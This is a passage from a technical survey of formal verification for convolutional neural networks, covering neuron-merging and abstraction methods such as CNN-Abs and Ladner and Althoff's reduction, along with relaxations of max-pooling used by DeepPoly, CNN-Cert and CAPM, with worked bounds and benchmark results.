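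The memory required depends on the number of sliders. A colour photograph of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values that an adversary can change, so a first layer with 32,768 neurons needs 3,072 generators of that size, which take up 403 MB. The full unrolled matrix takes up the same amount, because the generators are its columns multiplied by $\epsilon$. Each unstable ReLU that the verifier relaxes adds another generator, so 3,000 of them would almost double the total. But if the input set contains only changes in brightness, as in one of the tests by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, there is one slider and one generator of 131 kB. Forward propagation therefore suits input sets with few degrees of freedom. auto_LiRPA also offers a forward mode and combinations of forward and backward propagation.

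ImageStars can also describe a ReLU network exactly if the verifier splits the set at every unstable ReLU, as in branch and bound, and adds the sign condition to each half as an inequality. This lets NNV compute the complete set of inputs that violate a property, not just a single counterexample. But the number of sets can double at each split, and once inequalities constrain the sliders, the verifier has to solve a linear programme to find a neuron's exact range. Kaulen and colleagues ranked NNV fifth and nnenum sixth of seven tools in 2025, but rankings depend on much more than how a tool represents convolutions.

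### One number per layer

Some methods use no coefficients and describe each linear layer by its largest singular value, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input, measured by Euclidean length. ReLUs and non-overlapping max-pooling cannot stretch a change, so the product of the singular values and the length of the input change limits how far the output can move. In the running example, the convolution's largest singular value is about 4.24, and the row (1, 1, −1, −1) that computes the margin has length 2. Changing all sixteen pixels by 0.1 is a change of length 0.4, so the bound allows the margin to fall by 3.39, from 2 to −1.39. Intervals give a tighter bound of −0.4. For changes of Euclidean length at most 0.1, the method proves robustness with a margin of at least 1.15, although backward propagation gives 1.72. Boopathy and colleagues classify such global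 bounds as scalable but trivial, which is roughly right for deep networks because the factors multiply across layers.

The Fourier transform gives a convolution's singular values quickly, but it assumes circular padding, in which a kernel that leaves the image on the right re-enters on the left. Every pixel then has the same surroundings, so the convolution turns a wave into a wave of the same frequency and changes only its size and phase. With one channel, the singular values are the factors by which the convolution scales these waves. Under zero padding this no longer holds, because neurons at the border read fewer pixels. For the running example, the Fourier formula gives a largest singular value of 6, which is a safe but loose bound. On a 2×2 image with the same kernel it gives 0, because under circular padding each pixel's left and right neighbours are the same pixel and cancel. The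 true value is 2, so a verifier that relied on the formula would wrongly conclude that no change to the image affects the output. For a stride of 1, the verifier can make the formula sound by first adding enough rows and columns of zeros that the kernel cannot wrap around from one edge of the image to the other.

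## Shrinking the network before verifying it

In a photograph of a truck under a clear sky, large groups of neighbouring pixels have almost the same colour. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so the neurons covering such an area have almost equal outputs. A verifier that treats each of these neurons separately repeats much of its work. The third approach removes many of these neurons before verification and bounds the resulting error, so that a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original.

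If a verifier had to keep only a tenth of the neurons in each of two layers of 32,768 neurons, a full array of coefficients between the layers would shrink from 4.3 GB to 43 MB. That is about the size of the patches for a single 3×3 convolution, but unlike the patches, the array would not grow with the number of layers in between.

For complete verifiers, the number of unstable ReLUs matters more than memory. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on speeding up branch and bound, removing one unstable ReLU halves the worst-case number of cases. Removing ten therefore divides that number by 1,024, but it doesn't change if the removed ReLUs are stable.

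### CNN-Abs: cutting connections and restoring them

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents a tool called CNN-Abs. It starts at the deepest convolutional or pooling layer that has no dense layer before it, which is the pooling layer in the running example. CNN-Abs computes sound bounds for every neuron in that layer, here [2.4, 3.6] for each of the four pooled values. It then deletes the connections leading into these neurons and turns each neuron into an input that can take any value within its bounds. Earlier neurons no longer affect the scores, so CNN-Abs deletes them too. This leaves only the dense head, with four inputs, which an ordinary dense-network verifier can handle.

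A proof about this small network also holds for the original network because every image in the input set produces pooled values within the bounds. The solver can choose those values, and they give the same scores as in the original. So if no choice of values within the bounds lets class B win, no image in the input set does either. Conv-Reluplex lacks this guarantee because its users choose the range of the features.

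A counterexample found in the smaller network may not hold in the original. The solver can choose (2.4, 2.4, 3.6, 3.6), for which class B wins by 0.4, although no image in the input set produces these values. CNN-Abs tests each counterexample by running its image through the original network, and marks it as spurious if the original classifies that image correctly. In the first small network, however, no pixel is connected to a score, so the solver's image is arbitrary and this test will find a real adversarial example only by chance.

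If the solver returns a spurious counterexample, CNN-Abs restores the connections into some of the freed neurons, along with the deleted neurons that feed them, and runs the solver again. It repeats this if necessary until it has rebuilt the original network, so the procedure is complete if the solver is complete.

In the running example, the proof depends on which neurons are restored. Restoring only the top left value $v_1$ doesn't help, because $v_1$ can still fall to 2.4 while the other three take their worst values. Restoring $v_1$ and $v_2$ doesn't help either, because they have no pixels in common. But $v_1$ and $v_3$ share four pixels, so if both are restored, their difference cannot fall below −0.4. The margin is then at least $2-0.4-1.2=0.4$, which proves the property with half of the convolution's outputs still missing.

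CNN-Abs ranks neurons individually, for example by their distance from the centre of the map or by their average value on test images of the same class. On 100 images, it solved between 75 and 77 queries with each of its five rankings, and 73 with a random order. The choice of ranking may have made little difference partly because none of the rankings takes shared pixels into account.

The method suits convolutional layers because each neuron in them feeds only a few neurons in the next layer. Some earlier neurons may therefore affect the scores only through one pooled value, and freeing that value lets the method delete them all. In a fully connected network, freeing a few neurons deletes almost no others, because the earlier neurons still affect the scores through the neurons that remain.

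Ostrovsky and colleagues tested CNN-Abs on three MNIST networks with 2,719, 4,564 and 4,636 neurons. They used Marabou, a complete verifier that combines case splitting with linear programming, as the back end. They ran 900 queries, each checking whether the runner-up class could win within an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03. With a limit of one hour per query, CNN-Abs solved 573 and Marabou alone solved 506. On the queries that both solved, CNN-Abs reduced the average running time by 15.7% and the median by 24.6%. CNN-Abs also used a new, tighter relaxation of max-pooling, which may account for part of the gain.

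The following table shows how much of the network CNN-Abs needed for the queries it solved.

| Result | Bounds alone | All neurons in the layer free | Some restored | Original network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property proved | 147 | 349 | 17 | 13 | 526 |
| Counterexample found | 0 | 9 | 5 | 33 | 47 |

Partly restored networks decided only 22 of the 573 queries. The only information most proofs needed from the convolutional layers was bounds on their last outputs, while most counterexamples needed the whole network. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that slow, gradual refinement is ineffective. The networks were also small for 2022, since GPUPoly, an incomplete verifier, had already proved properties of networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

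### Merging neurons and keeping the error as an interval

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, remove neurons from every hidden layer. They sort neurons into buckets, each with a centre $y$ and a tolerance $\delta$. A bucket contains neurons whose outputs stay between $y-\delta$ and $y+\delta$ over the whole input set. The method replaces these neurons with the constant $y$ and adds the possible error to the next layer's bias, which becomes an interval.

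Let $B$ be the set of merged neurons in layer $k$, $\bar B$ the remaining neurons and $\mathcal I_k$ the output intervals. The next linear layer then has

$$\widehat W_{k+1}=W_{k+1(\cdot,\bar B)},\qquad \widehat b_{k+1}=b_{k+1}\oplus W_{k+1(\cdot,B)}\,\mathcal I_{k(B)} .$$

The first equation deletes the merged neurons' columns from the weight matrix. The second multiplies those columns by the neurons' intervals and adds the result to the bias, using interval addition ($\oplus$). The constant $y$ doesn't appear separately because the intervals already include it.

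In the running example, $v_2$ and $v_4$ both lie in [2.4, 3.6] and fit into a bucket with $y=3$ and $\delta=0.6$. Ladner and Althoff state their rule for activation functions that act on one neuron at a time, but replacing a value by its bounds is equally sound after max-pooling. Merging the two values turns the class scores into

$$A=v_1+[4.4,\,5.6],\qquad B=v_3+[2.4,\,3.6].$$

Each score is therefore within 0.6 of what it would be if the merged value were exactly 3. The margin is at least $v_1-v_3+4.4-3.6$, and since $v_1-v_3\ge-0.4$, it is at least 0.4. The true minimum is 1.2, so the merge loosens the bound by 0.8, but the proof still succeeds. CNN-Abs gave the same bound after restoring $v_1$ and $v_3$.

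The merge also removes the right half of the convolution's outputs, which includes all four unstable ReLUs, so a complete verifier has no ReLUs left to split. Merging $v_1$ and $v_3$ instead would give the same bound but keep all four unstable ReLUs. Merging all four pooled values gives a bound of −0.4, the same as interval propagation, because the head then receives only intervals.

Storing the error as intervals can lose more precision than freeing a neuron does. Suppose a merged value in [2.4, 3.6] fed both class scores with weight 1. CNN-Abs would keep it as one variable, so its effect on the margin would cancel. Putting a separate interval in each bias would add an error of up to 1.2 to the margin in either direction. Appending a layer that computes the margin avoids this error only if the verifier combines that layer with the dense layer before merging.

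The error from merging neurons depends on each neuron's own interval, so it is the same however the method groups them. A neuron whose output barely changes over the input set would be just as safe to remove if no other neuron resembled it. Similarity only affects which neurons the algorithm selects, because the algorithm centres each bucket on a neuron and requires the bucket to contain at least two. The reduction therefore depends more on narrow intervals than on neighbouring pixels having the same colour.

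The algorithm builds the smaller network during verification. At each layer, it uses interval arithmetic to bound the next layer's outputs, merges neurons, and then passes a zonotope, which is more precise than intervals, through the remaining neurons. A zonotope is like Zhang and Xu's hybrid zonotope without the switches and equations. Their method similarly removes neurons that hardly affect the next layer. The algorithm starts with a small target for the share of neurons to keep and searches for a tolerance that meets it. If the proof fails, it raises the target, up to 100%, which means using the original network.

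A reduced network is valid only for the input set that produced it and for subsets of that set. A verifier therefore needs a new reduced network for each image, but can reuse that network when it splits the input set into smaller parts. Ladner and Althoff did this on a small aircraft-control network, where they kept 61% of the neurons and cut the time from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds.

### Superpixels and the measured reduction

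To apply the merging to images, Ladner and Althoff put a small network that returns the image unchanged in front of the classifier, and merge neurons in the small network's hidden layer. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a truck with $\epsilon=0.01$, all 3,072 colour values fit into 21 buckets. Drawing each value at the centre of its bucket reduces the picture from 983 colours to 178 and produces uniform areas that the paper calls superpixels.

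The method is less precise than the picture suggests. Under the merging rule, each of the 21 values is a constant with an error interval, so the next layer receives only intervals, and the information about which pixel caused which change is lost. Merging only some of the pixels works better in practice. On an MNIST convolutional network with sigmoid activations, the preprocessing left an average of 28 of the 784 input neurons and reduced the total time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

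On three CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional and three dense layers, the automatic method kept about 10% of the neurons on average at $\epsilon=0.01$. With a fixed tolerance of 0.01 instead, merging left 5% to 15% of the neurons in dense MNIST networks, and the verifier still succeeded on all the test images. Ladner and Althoff also reduced a CIFAR-10 network with up to 32,768 neurons per layer, but they don't report how many images they verified on it.

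Their most informative experiment varies the tolerance on two dense networks, each with six hidden layers of 200 neurons. The table gives the results for $\epsilon=0.005$. The share verified is a fraction of the images that the same verifier could verify on the original network.

| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid, neurons kept | Sigmoid, images verified | ReLU, neurons kept | ReLU, images verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
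| 0.1 | 23.9% | 69% | 55.0% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37.0% | 99% | 55.0% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42.4% | 100% | 55.7% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 63.8% | 100% | 56.2% | 100% |

The tolerance affects how many neurons are removed from the sigmoid network but has little effect on the number removed from the ReLU network, because most of the neurons removed there are negative before the ReLU for every input. Removing them causes no error, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases in branch and bound either, because they are stable. For the ReLU network, raising the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.1 removed almost no more neurons and lost a quarter of the proofs.

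Merging neurons also makes it hard to keep the network's convolutions. Ladner and Althoff first unroll each convolution into a matrix. Removing neurons from scattered positions then breaks the matrix's regular pattern, so the verifier can't use transposed convolutions or store patches of a fixed shape. CNN-Abs likewise passes a fully connected network to its solver.

### When the margin is too small for the error

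The main objection to reduction is that it loosens the bounds, which matters most when a property only just holds. If the constant in class A's score were 1 instead of 2, the running example would still be robust, with a minimum margin of 0.2. But after $v_2$ and $v_4$ were merged, the verifier could only show a margin of at least −0.6.

The usual reply is refinement, which starts with a very small network and enlarges it only for the images that need it. In one of Ladner and Althoff's harder cases, an MNIST digit 6 at $\epsilon=0.01$, the proof succeeded once the reduced network had 30% of the original's neurons. Refinement works well if most images are easy. If an image needs the full network, the time spent on smaller ones is wasted. The results of CNN-Abs suggest that few queries fall between these two extremes.

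Refinement may be more useful when a user has many related queries about one image. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of pixels that fixes the predicted class even when all the other pixels vary within a given range. Their basic procedure tries to drop each pixel in turn, using one verification query per pixel. They run these queries on a network reduced by Ladner and Althoff's merging. Any set of pixels that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original, though a set that is insufficient for the reduced network may still be sufficient for the original. Fast queries on a small network can therefore eliminate many pixels, leaving fewer to test on larger networks. Bassan and colleagues report smaller explanations and shorter running times than earlier verification-based methods.

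### Retraining gives a different network

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents R4V, a tool that also makes networks smaller, but without bounding the error. R4V can drop whole layers, reduce the number of kernels or neurons in a layer, and remove the shortcut from a residual block. It then trains the new network to imitate the original's outputs, a technique called distillation.

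The main test used DAVE-2, a steering network for a self-driving car with 82,669 neurons. A verifier called Neurify took more than five hours per property on average and returned "unknown" for all ten safety properties. After R4V removed three convolutional and two dense layers, Neurify proved all ten in an average of about 41 minutes each.

These proofs don't establish any property of the original network. Shriver and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee that the two networks compute the same function. They measure the mean squared error between the networks' outputs on a set of images, which doesn't limit the largest difference over an $\epsilon$-ball. In the running example, a network that returned the scores 8 and 6 for every image would agree with the original on the test image and be provably robust for any $\epsilon$. But the original is not robust at $\epsilon=0.3$,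 where its margin can fall to −0.4.

Proofs can become easier as the smaller network imitates the original less accurately. Neurify proved all ten properties in seconds for a version of DAVE-2 with only 11 neurons, but that version's error relative to the original was 0.062, far above the limit of 0.01 that Shriver and colleagues had set. Another version dropped only two dense layers and had an error of 0.003, but verifying it took just under three hours per property. A developer who deploys that version can rely on its proofs, which is how Shriver and colleagues intend R4V to be used.

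Merging neurons without retraining can have the same problem. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges two neurons if their outputs on a batch of sample inputs are closely correlated and they are active on nearly the same samples. The two neurons may behave differently on other inputs, so this test alone doesn't support a proof. *MUC-G4* (2025) treats a compressed network as a new verification problem. It looks for small sets of constraints that contradict each other and uses them to guide the new search.

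### Proofs of the reduction itself

Even when a merging rule is sound, a bug in the program that applies it can make the verification result wrong. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a two-part proof that an independent program can check. The first part shows that the reduced network's outputs include every output of the original, and the second shows that the property holds for the reduced network. They use Ladner and Althoff's merging for the reduction and Marabou for the second part. They describe this as work in progress and have not yet implemented or tested it.

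The paper's worked example happens to show why such checks are useful. It merges three hidden neurons, which adds an error interval of [−0.55, −0.45] to the output's bias. But the constraints printed for Marabou use [−0.05, 0.45], which are the paper's bounds for the output itself. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the two remaining neurons contribute 0.7, so these constraints would allow only outputs from 0.65 to 1.15. The true output is 0.2, so a proof based on these constraints could be false. To catch this, a checker would have to compare Marabou's constraints with the reduced network, as well as the reduced network with the original.

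Other recent work tries to reduce the number of cases without removing neurons. *SART* (2026) argues that a complete verifier doesn't need a separate binary variable for every unstable ReLU, and reformulates the problem to use fewer. This directly addresses the exponential part of the computation, which removing inactive neurons does not. For convolutional networks, the best evidence for merging neurons still seems to be Ladner and Althoff's 2023 experiments. Elboher and colleagues and Bassan and colleagues both build on their method.

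## Max-pooling as one operator or as a chain of ReLUs

Max-pooling is the only non-linear operation in the convolutional part of the network that takes several inputs, such as the four numbers in a 2×2 window. Most verifiers relax a ReLU, which takes one input, in similar ways, but they handle max-pooling in two different ways. Some bound the maximum directly, as a single operator. Others rewrite it as a chain of subtractions, ReLUs and additions, so that a tool built for ReLU networks can handle it without new code. Both versions compute the same function, but they can give very different bounds.

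In the running example, interval bounds show which neuron is largest in each window at $\epsilon=0.1$, but not at $\epsilon=0.15$. In the top left window at $\epsilon=0.15$, neuron (1,1) lies in [2.1, 3.9] and neuron (0,1) in [1.4, 2.6], while the other two are always zero. The other three windows each have two neurons with these same overlapping ranges, and their remaining neurons are too small to be the maximum.

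The network is still robust. Neuron (1,1) minus neuron (0,1) equals one light pixel minus one dark pixel in row 2, which is at least 0.7, so neuron (1,1) is larger for every image in the input set. The same holds in the other windows, and the true minimum margin is $2-8\times0.15=0.8$. A verifier that uses only the two neurons' ranges can't establish that neuron (1,1) is always larger.

### Bounding the maximum directly

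Max-pooling is monotonic, meaning that raising an input never lowers the maximum. If a window's inputs $x_i$ lie in $[l_i,u_i]$, interval propagation therefore bounds the maximum below by the largest $l_i$ and above by the largest $u_i$. Bai and colleagues mistakenly call max-pooling non-monotonic and give this as a reason why earlier interval methods did not cover it, but their own method uses these interval bounds.

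At $\epsilon=0.15$ every pooled value lies in [2.1, 3.9], so intervals give a margin of at least $6.2-7.8=-1.6$.

If one input's lower bound is at least as high as every other input's upper bound, DeepPoly replaces the maximum with that input. Otherwise, it uses the input with the highest lower bound as a lower bound on the output, and the constant $\max_i u_i$ as the upper bound. In the example, no input meets the first condition, so DeepPoly bounds class B's two pooled values above by the constant 3.9. This constant has no pixel terms that could cancel against class A's, and the margin is again −1.6.

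The dominance test is also sensitive to ties. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the two ranges are [2.4, 3.6] and [1.6, 2.4], which touch at 2.4. A program that tests for "greater than or equal" gets the exact margin of 1.2, while one that tests for "greater than" uses the constant instead and gets −0.4. In floating-point arithmetic, a rounding error could change which result a program gets.

A sloping upper bound can do better. Choose any number $\gamma$ that is at least as large as every $l_i$ and no larger than any $u_i$. Then

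$$\max_i x_i\;\le\;\gamma+\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-l_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{u_i-\gamma}{u_i-l_i}.$$

To see why, suppose that $x_k$ is the largest input. The other terms of the sum are never negative, so the bound holds if $x_k\le\gamma+w_k(x_k-l_k)$. Both sides of this inequality are linear in $x_k$, so it is enough to check the endpoints. The right-hand side is $\gamma\ge l_k$ when $x_k=l_k$ and $u_k$ when $x_k=u_k$.

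For two inputs in [0, 1], the upper bound on $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is $\gamma+(1-\gamma)(x_1+x_2)$. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the constant 1, and $\gamma=0$ gives $x_1+x_2$. The minimum of these two, $\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$, is the tightest concave upper bound on this square. Values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 give weighted averages of the two, and a verifier could search for the best $\gamma$ as α-CROWN searches for the best ReLU slopes.

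CNN-Cert chooses $\gamma$ so that the weights add up to 1. In the running example this means $\gamma=2.4$, with weights of 5/6 and 1/6. The bottom left pooled value is then at most

$$\tfrac56\,\hat z_{(2,1)}+\tfrac16\,\hat z_{(3,1)}+\tfrac5{12},$$

where $\hat z$ denotes the pre-activations, which the ReLU leaves unchanged here. With the same bound on the bottom right value, and with neurons (1,1) and (1,2) as lower bounds on class A's pooled values, most of the shared pixels cancel and the margin is at least 0.2. That proves the property. The two extreme choices, $\gamma=2.6$ and $\gamma=2.1$, give 0.13 and −0.2.

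Other methods also model max-pooling as one operator. MaxLin, a verifier from 2024, derives tighter linear bounds for the whole pooling window. PRIMA computes approximate convex hulls for small groups of neurons, so its constraints can link several outputs. Zhang and Xu's hybrid zonotopes can represent the maximum of a single window exactly, because the maximum is piecewise linear, but their method loses the links between windows.

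### Exact encoding with one binary variable per input

A mixed-integer solver can model the maximum $y$ exactly. For each input, the verifier adds a variable $a_i$ that must be 0 or 1 and indicates whether that input wins:

$$y\ge x_i,\qquad y\le x_i+(U_i-l_i)(1-a_i),\qquad \sum_i a_i=1.$$

Here $U_i$ is the largest upper bound among the other inputs. If $a_i=1$, the constraints force $y=x_i$. If $a_i=0$, the upper constraint has no effect, because $x_i\ge l_i$ and the maximum is at most $U_i$. An input that cannot be the maximum needs no variable, so each window in the running example needs two variables at $\epsilon=0.15$ and none at $\epsilon=0.1$.

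As with the ReLU encoding, the solver starts with fractional values of the binary variables. For two inputs in [0, 1] the upper constraints become $y\le x_1+1-a_1$ and $y\le x_2+a_1$, and adding them gives

$$y\le\frac{x_1+x_2+1}{2}.$$

This is the sloping bound with $\gamma=\frac12$. In the running example, the same calculation gives the weights 5/6 and 1/6 again. So the exact encoding starts from the same upper bound as CNN-Cert.

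### The chain

The maximum of two numbers needs only one ReLU:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

If $x_2$ is larger, the ReLU adds the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing. For a larger window, the verifier repeats this step with one new input at a time. CAPM starts from zero:

$$y_0=0,\qquad y_j=y_{j-1}+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-y_{j-1}).$$

The last $y_j$ is the largest of the inputs and zero. Pooling follows a ReLU in CAPM's networks, so no input is negative and including zero doesn't change the maximum. Including it makes every step of the chain identical but adds one ReLU per window. That ReLU's input is never negative, so it needn't loosen the bound.

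Starting the chain from zero can give the wrong maximum in a network that pools values of either sign and has no ReLU afterwards. For a window containing −3, −1, −2 and −4, the chain returns 0 instead of −1. Starting from the first input avoids this problem.

To relax the chain on the square $[0,1]^2$, the verifier bounds $d=x_2-x_1$ by [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(d)\le(d+1)/2$, and so

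$$y\le x_1+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=\frac{x_1+x_2+1}{2}.$$

This is the same upper bound that the relaxed binary encoding gives. At $x_1=x_2=1$ it allows an output of 1.5, although the maximum is 1, and at $x_1=x_2=0$ it allows 0.5, although the maximum is 0. The lower bound is exact, because the triangle's two lower edges give $y\ge x_1$ and $y\ge x_2$.

The chain's bounds become looser with each input, because each link relaxes a value that is already too high. For four inputs in [0, 1], the upper bound is

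$$y\le\frac{x_1+x_2}{8}+\frac{x_3}{4}+\frac{x_4}{2}+\frac78 .$$

It also depends on the order of the inputs, although the maximum doesn't. The table compares it with direct upper bounds on the same window.

| Upper bound for four inputs in [0, 1] | Average over all inputs | When all inputs are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 0.80 | 1 |
| Tightest concave bound, $\min(1,\sum x_i)$ | 0.99 | 1 |
| DeepPoly's constant | 1.00 | 1 |
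| One sloping bound with weights of ¼ | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Chain | 1.375 | 1.875 |

So when all four inputs have the same range, DeepPoly's constant bound is almost as tight as the best concave bound, and the chain of ReLUs gives the loosest bound. When one input is usually the largest, as in the running example, the sloping bounds are better. A linear programme can easily include both the constant and a sloping bound as constraints, but backward bound propagation can use only one of them for each window.

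### CAPM's bounds along the chain

To relax the ReLU in each link, the verifier needs bounds on the difference $x_j-y_{j-1}$. Bai and colleagues think a full backward pass for every link of every chain would take too much computation, so they subtract intervals instead. The lower bound on the difference is the lower bound on $x_j$ minus the upper bound on $y_{j-1}$, and the upper bound is the upper bound on $x_j$ minus the lower bound on $y_{j-1}$. The lower bound on $y_{j-1}$ is the largest lower bound among the inputs before $x_j$, and its upper bound is the largest of their upper bounds.

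In the top left window of the example, subtracting the intervals gives a range of $[2.1-2.6,\;3.9-1.4]=[-0.5,2.5]$ for the difference between neurons (1,1) and (0,1), so the ReLU appears to be unstable. The true range is only $[0.7,1.3]$, because interval subtraction doesn't account for the four pixels the two neurons share.

The verifier then propagates the bound backwards through the chain. Suppose the bound has a coefficient $\rho$ on $y_j$, and the line that replaces the ReLU has slope $s$. Then $x_j$ gets the coefficient $s\rho$ and $y_{j-1}$ gets $(1-s)\rho$. In the bottom left window, neuron (3,1) is last in the chain and the slope is 1/6, so 5/6 of the coefficient goes to neuron (2,1). If windows overlap, a neuron's coefficient is the sum of its coefficients from all the windows that contain it.

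Choosing the best slopes for the lower lines of the unstable ReLUs gives a lower bound of 0.2 on the margin in the example. CAPM uses a strategy similar to that of an earlier dual method by Wong and Kolter, which gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. With that choice, the bound drops to −0.23 and the proof fails.

| Treatment of max-pooling at $\epsilon=0.15$ | Lower bound on the margin |
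|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.6 |
| DeepPoly's rule | −1.6 |
| Chain with subtracted intervals, equal slopes | −0.23 |
| Chain with subtracted intervals, best slopes | 0.2 |
| One sloping bound per window, weights adding up to 1 | 0.2 |
| Chain or direct rule, differences bounded by backward propagation | 0.8 |
| True minimum | 0.8 |

The choice between operator and chain matters less here than how the verifier bounds the differences. If it carries each difference back to the pixels, the bounds show that the same neuron always has the largest value, so the maximum becomes linear in either version. The drawback is that this takes many backward passes. CAPM uses a shortcut that keeps its running time within $O(W^2NK)$, where $W$ is the width of the widest layer, $N$ the number of neurons and $K$ the size of the pooling window.

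### A limit on every ReLU encoding

Writing the maximum as $(x_1+x_2+|x_1-x_2|)/2$ and building the absolute value from two ReLUs does not avoid the value of 1.5 on the unit square, because relaxing these ReLUs gives the same upper bound as before.

Baader and colleagues prove that, for any finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers, the triangle relaxation fails to give the exact output range for at least one input box. The triangle is the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately, so every other single-neuron relaxation fails too. They find no such fundamental limit for piecewise linear functions of one variable.

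The proof assumes that a suitable network exists and removes its layers until only one is left. The remaining network has the form

$$b+w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

and they show that a network of this form still gives imprecise bounds. A single link of the chain has exactly this form.

The theorem applies to ReLU encodings, not to verifiers that treat the maximum as one operator. For that operator, interval bounds give the exact output range over any box. This favours treating the maximum as one operator, but only for the pooling step, since the example still produced a margin of −1.6 with an exact range for each pooled value.

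Relaxations that constrain several neurons jointly can also avoid the limit. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that such a relaxation can bound the maximum of any number of inputs in [0, 1] exactly, even when ReLUs compute it. For two inputs, let $r=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, so that the maximum is $y=x_1+r$. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, $r\le x_2$ and $r\le 1-x_1$. Adding $x_1$ to both sides gives $y\le x_1+x_2$ and $y\le 1$, which together form the tightest concave upper bound on $y$. The triangle relaxation cannot include these constraints on $r$ because it bounds $r$ using only the difference $x_2-x_1$.

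### Swapping ReLU and max-pooling

Applying a ReLU to every input and then taking the maximum gives the same result as taking the maximum first:

$$\max_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\max_i x_i\big).$$

ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the largest input stays the largest and max-pooling gives the same result before or after ReLU. The same is true of sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU. With average pooling, swapping the two steps can change the result. The values 3 and −3 give 1.5 if ReLU comes first and 0 if pooling comes first.

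With non-overlapping 2×2 windows, pooling before the ReLU leaves one ReLU per window instead of four, so the running example has 4 ReLUs instead of 16. More importantly, all four unstable ReLUs disappear. The largest pre-activation in every window is at least 2.1, so the ReLU after pooling is always active. A complete verifier then has no ReLUs to split, although it may still have to determine which input in a window is largest.

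The swap also shows that CAPM's encoding has a redundant ReLU layer. A chain that starts from zero computes the larger of zero and the maximum of its inputs, which is what the ReLU and pooling do together. In the example, chains applied directly to the pre-activations would need 16 ReLUs, while CAPM uses 16 before the chains and another 16 in them.

When pooling comes before the ReLU, the verifier relaxes the maximum over wider ranges, because the ReLU has not yet cut off the negative values. This does not always loosen the final bound. For example, if two pre-activations both range over [−5, 1], relaxing the max-pooling chain and the ReLU gives the upper bound $(x_1+x_2+16)/12$ whichever comes first.

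### Padding a pooling layer

Pooling layers can have padding too, but zeros are usually the wrong value for it. PyTorch and ONNX pad max-pooling layers with minus infinity so that the padding is never the maximum. Zhang and Xu define max-pooling with a border of zeros, probably because they reuse the matrix that pads their convolutions. A matrix that adds a border to a vector of pixels can only fill it with zeros, and its entries can't be minus infinity.

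The two definitions agree when all inputs are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU. Suppose instead that the running example pooled its pre-activations with a 2×2 window, stride 2 and padding 1. The top left window would then contain three border cells and neuron (0,0), whose value is −2. PyTorch would return −2, while Zhang and Xu's definition would return 0. If a ReLU came next, it would turn both values into 0. If a dense layer came next, a verifier using Zhang and Xu's definition would prove a property of a different network from the one PyTorch runs.

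In an optimisation problem, padding with minus infinity would produce infinite coefficients in the binary encoding and infinite differences in the chain. The simplest fix is to leave the border cells out of the window, so that windows at the edge have fewer inputs. In the matrix version, this means deleting the rows that select border cells. But if the network file has a separate layer that adds zeros before the pooling, those zeros are real inputs and have to stay.

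### CAPM's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Bai and colleagues added max-pooling to common benchmark networks and tried to verify 100 images on each. They compared CAPM with DeepPoly, PRIMA and the older, zonotope-based DeepZ. The table shows some of their MNIST results. "PGD" networks were trained on adversarial examples from PGD, a gradient-based attack.

| Network, training, ε | CAPM | DeepPoly | PRIMA | Seconds per image, CAPM | DeepPoly | PRIMA |
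|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| convSmall, ordinary, 0.03 | 65% | 40% | 79% | 1.14 | 9.47 | 229.8 |
| convSmall, PGD, 0.04 | 84% | 53% | 85% | 1.95 | 8.19 | 149.7 |
| convMed, ordinary, 0.01 | 93% | 95% | 96% | 4.67 | 10.74 | 15.39 |
| convMed, PGD, 0.04 | 89% | 87% | 93% | 4.56 | 10.93 | 58.77 |
| convBig, ordinary, 0.01 | 73% | 86% | 86% | 338 | 1,493 | 5,560 |

CAPM is the fastest of the three in every row, and on convSmall it verifies many more images than DeepPoly. PRIMA verifies 14 more images than CAPM on the ordinarily trained convSmall but takes about 200 times as long. On convBig, the largest of these networks, both DeepPoly and PRIMA verify more images than CAPM. Bai and colleagues write that CAPM gives tighter results than DeepPoly on MNIST, but this is true of only some of their networks.

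CAPM does much better on CIFAR-10. On convSmall with $\epsilon=0.0024$, it verified 87.5% of the images, compared with 26% for PRIMA, 25% for DeepPoly and 1% for DeepZ. On convBig with $\epsilon=0.0006$, PRIMA took 6.5 days for 100 images and DeepPoly took three days. Bai and colleagues report that CAPM was 40 times as fast as PRIMA and 20 times as fast as DeepPoly. Both budgets are smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.0039), so neither includes any other image that such a file could store. The results are therefore useful for comparing verifiers but provide little information about attacks.

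It is also hard to tell how much of CAPM's advantage comes from the chain, because CAPM and DeepPoly use different slopes for the ordinary ReLUs as well. Running both pooling rules with the same ReLU slopes would isolate the chain's effect. The comparison leaves out CNN-Cert, which would have been the most informative competitor because its upper bound is the same as the chain's for two inputs and lower on average for four inputs with equal ranges.

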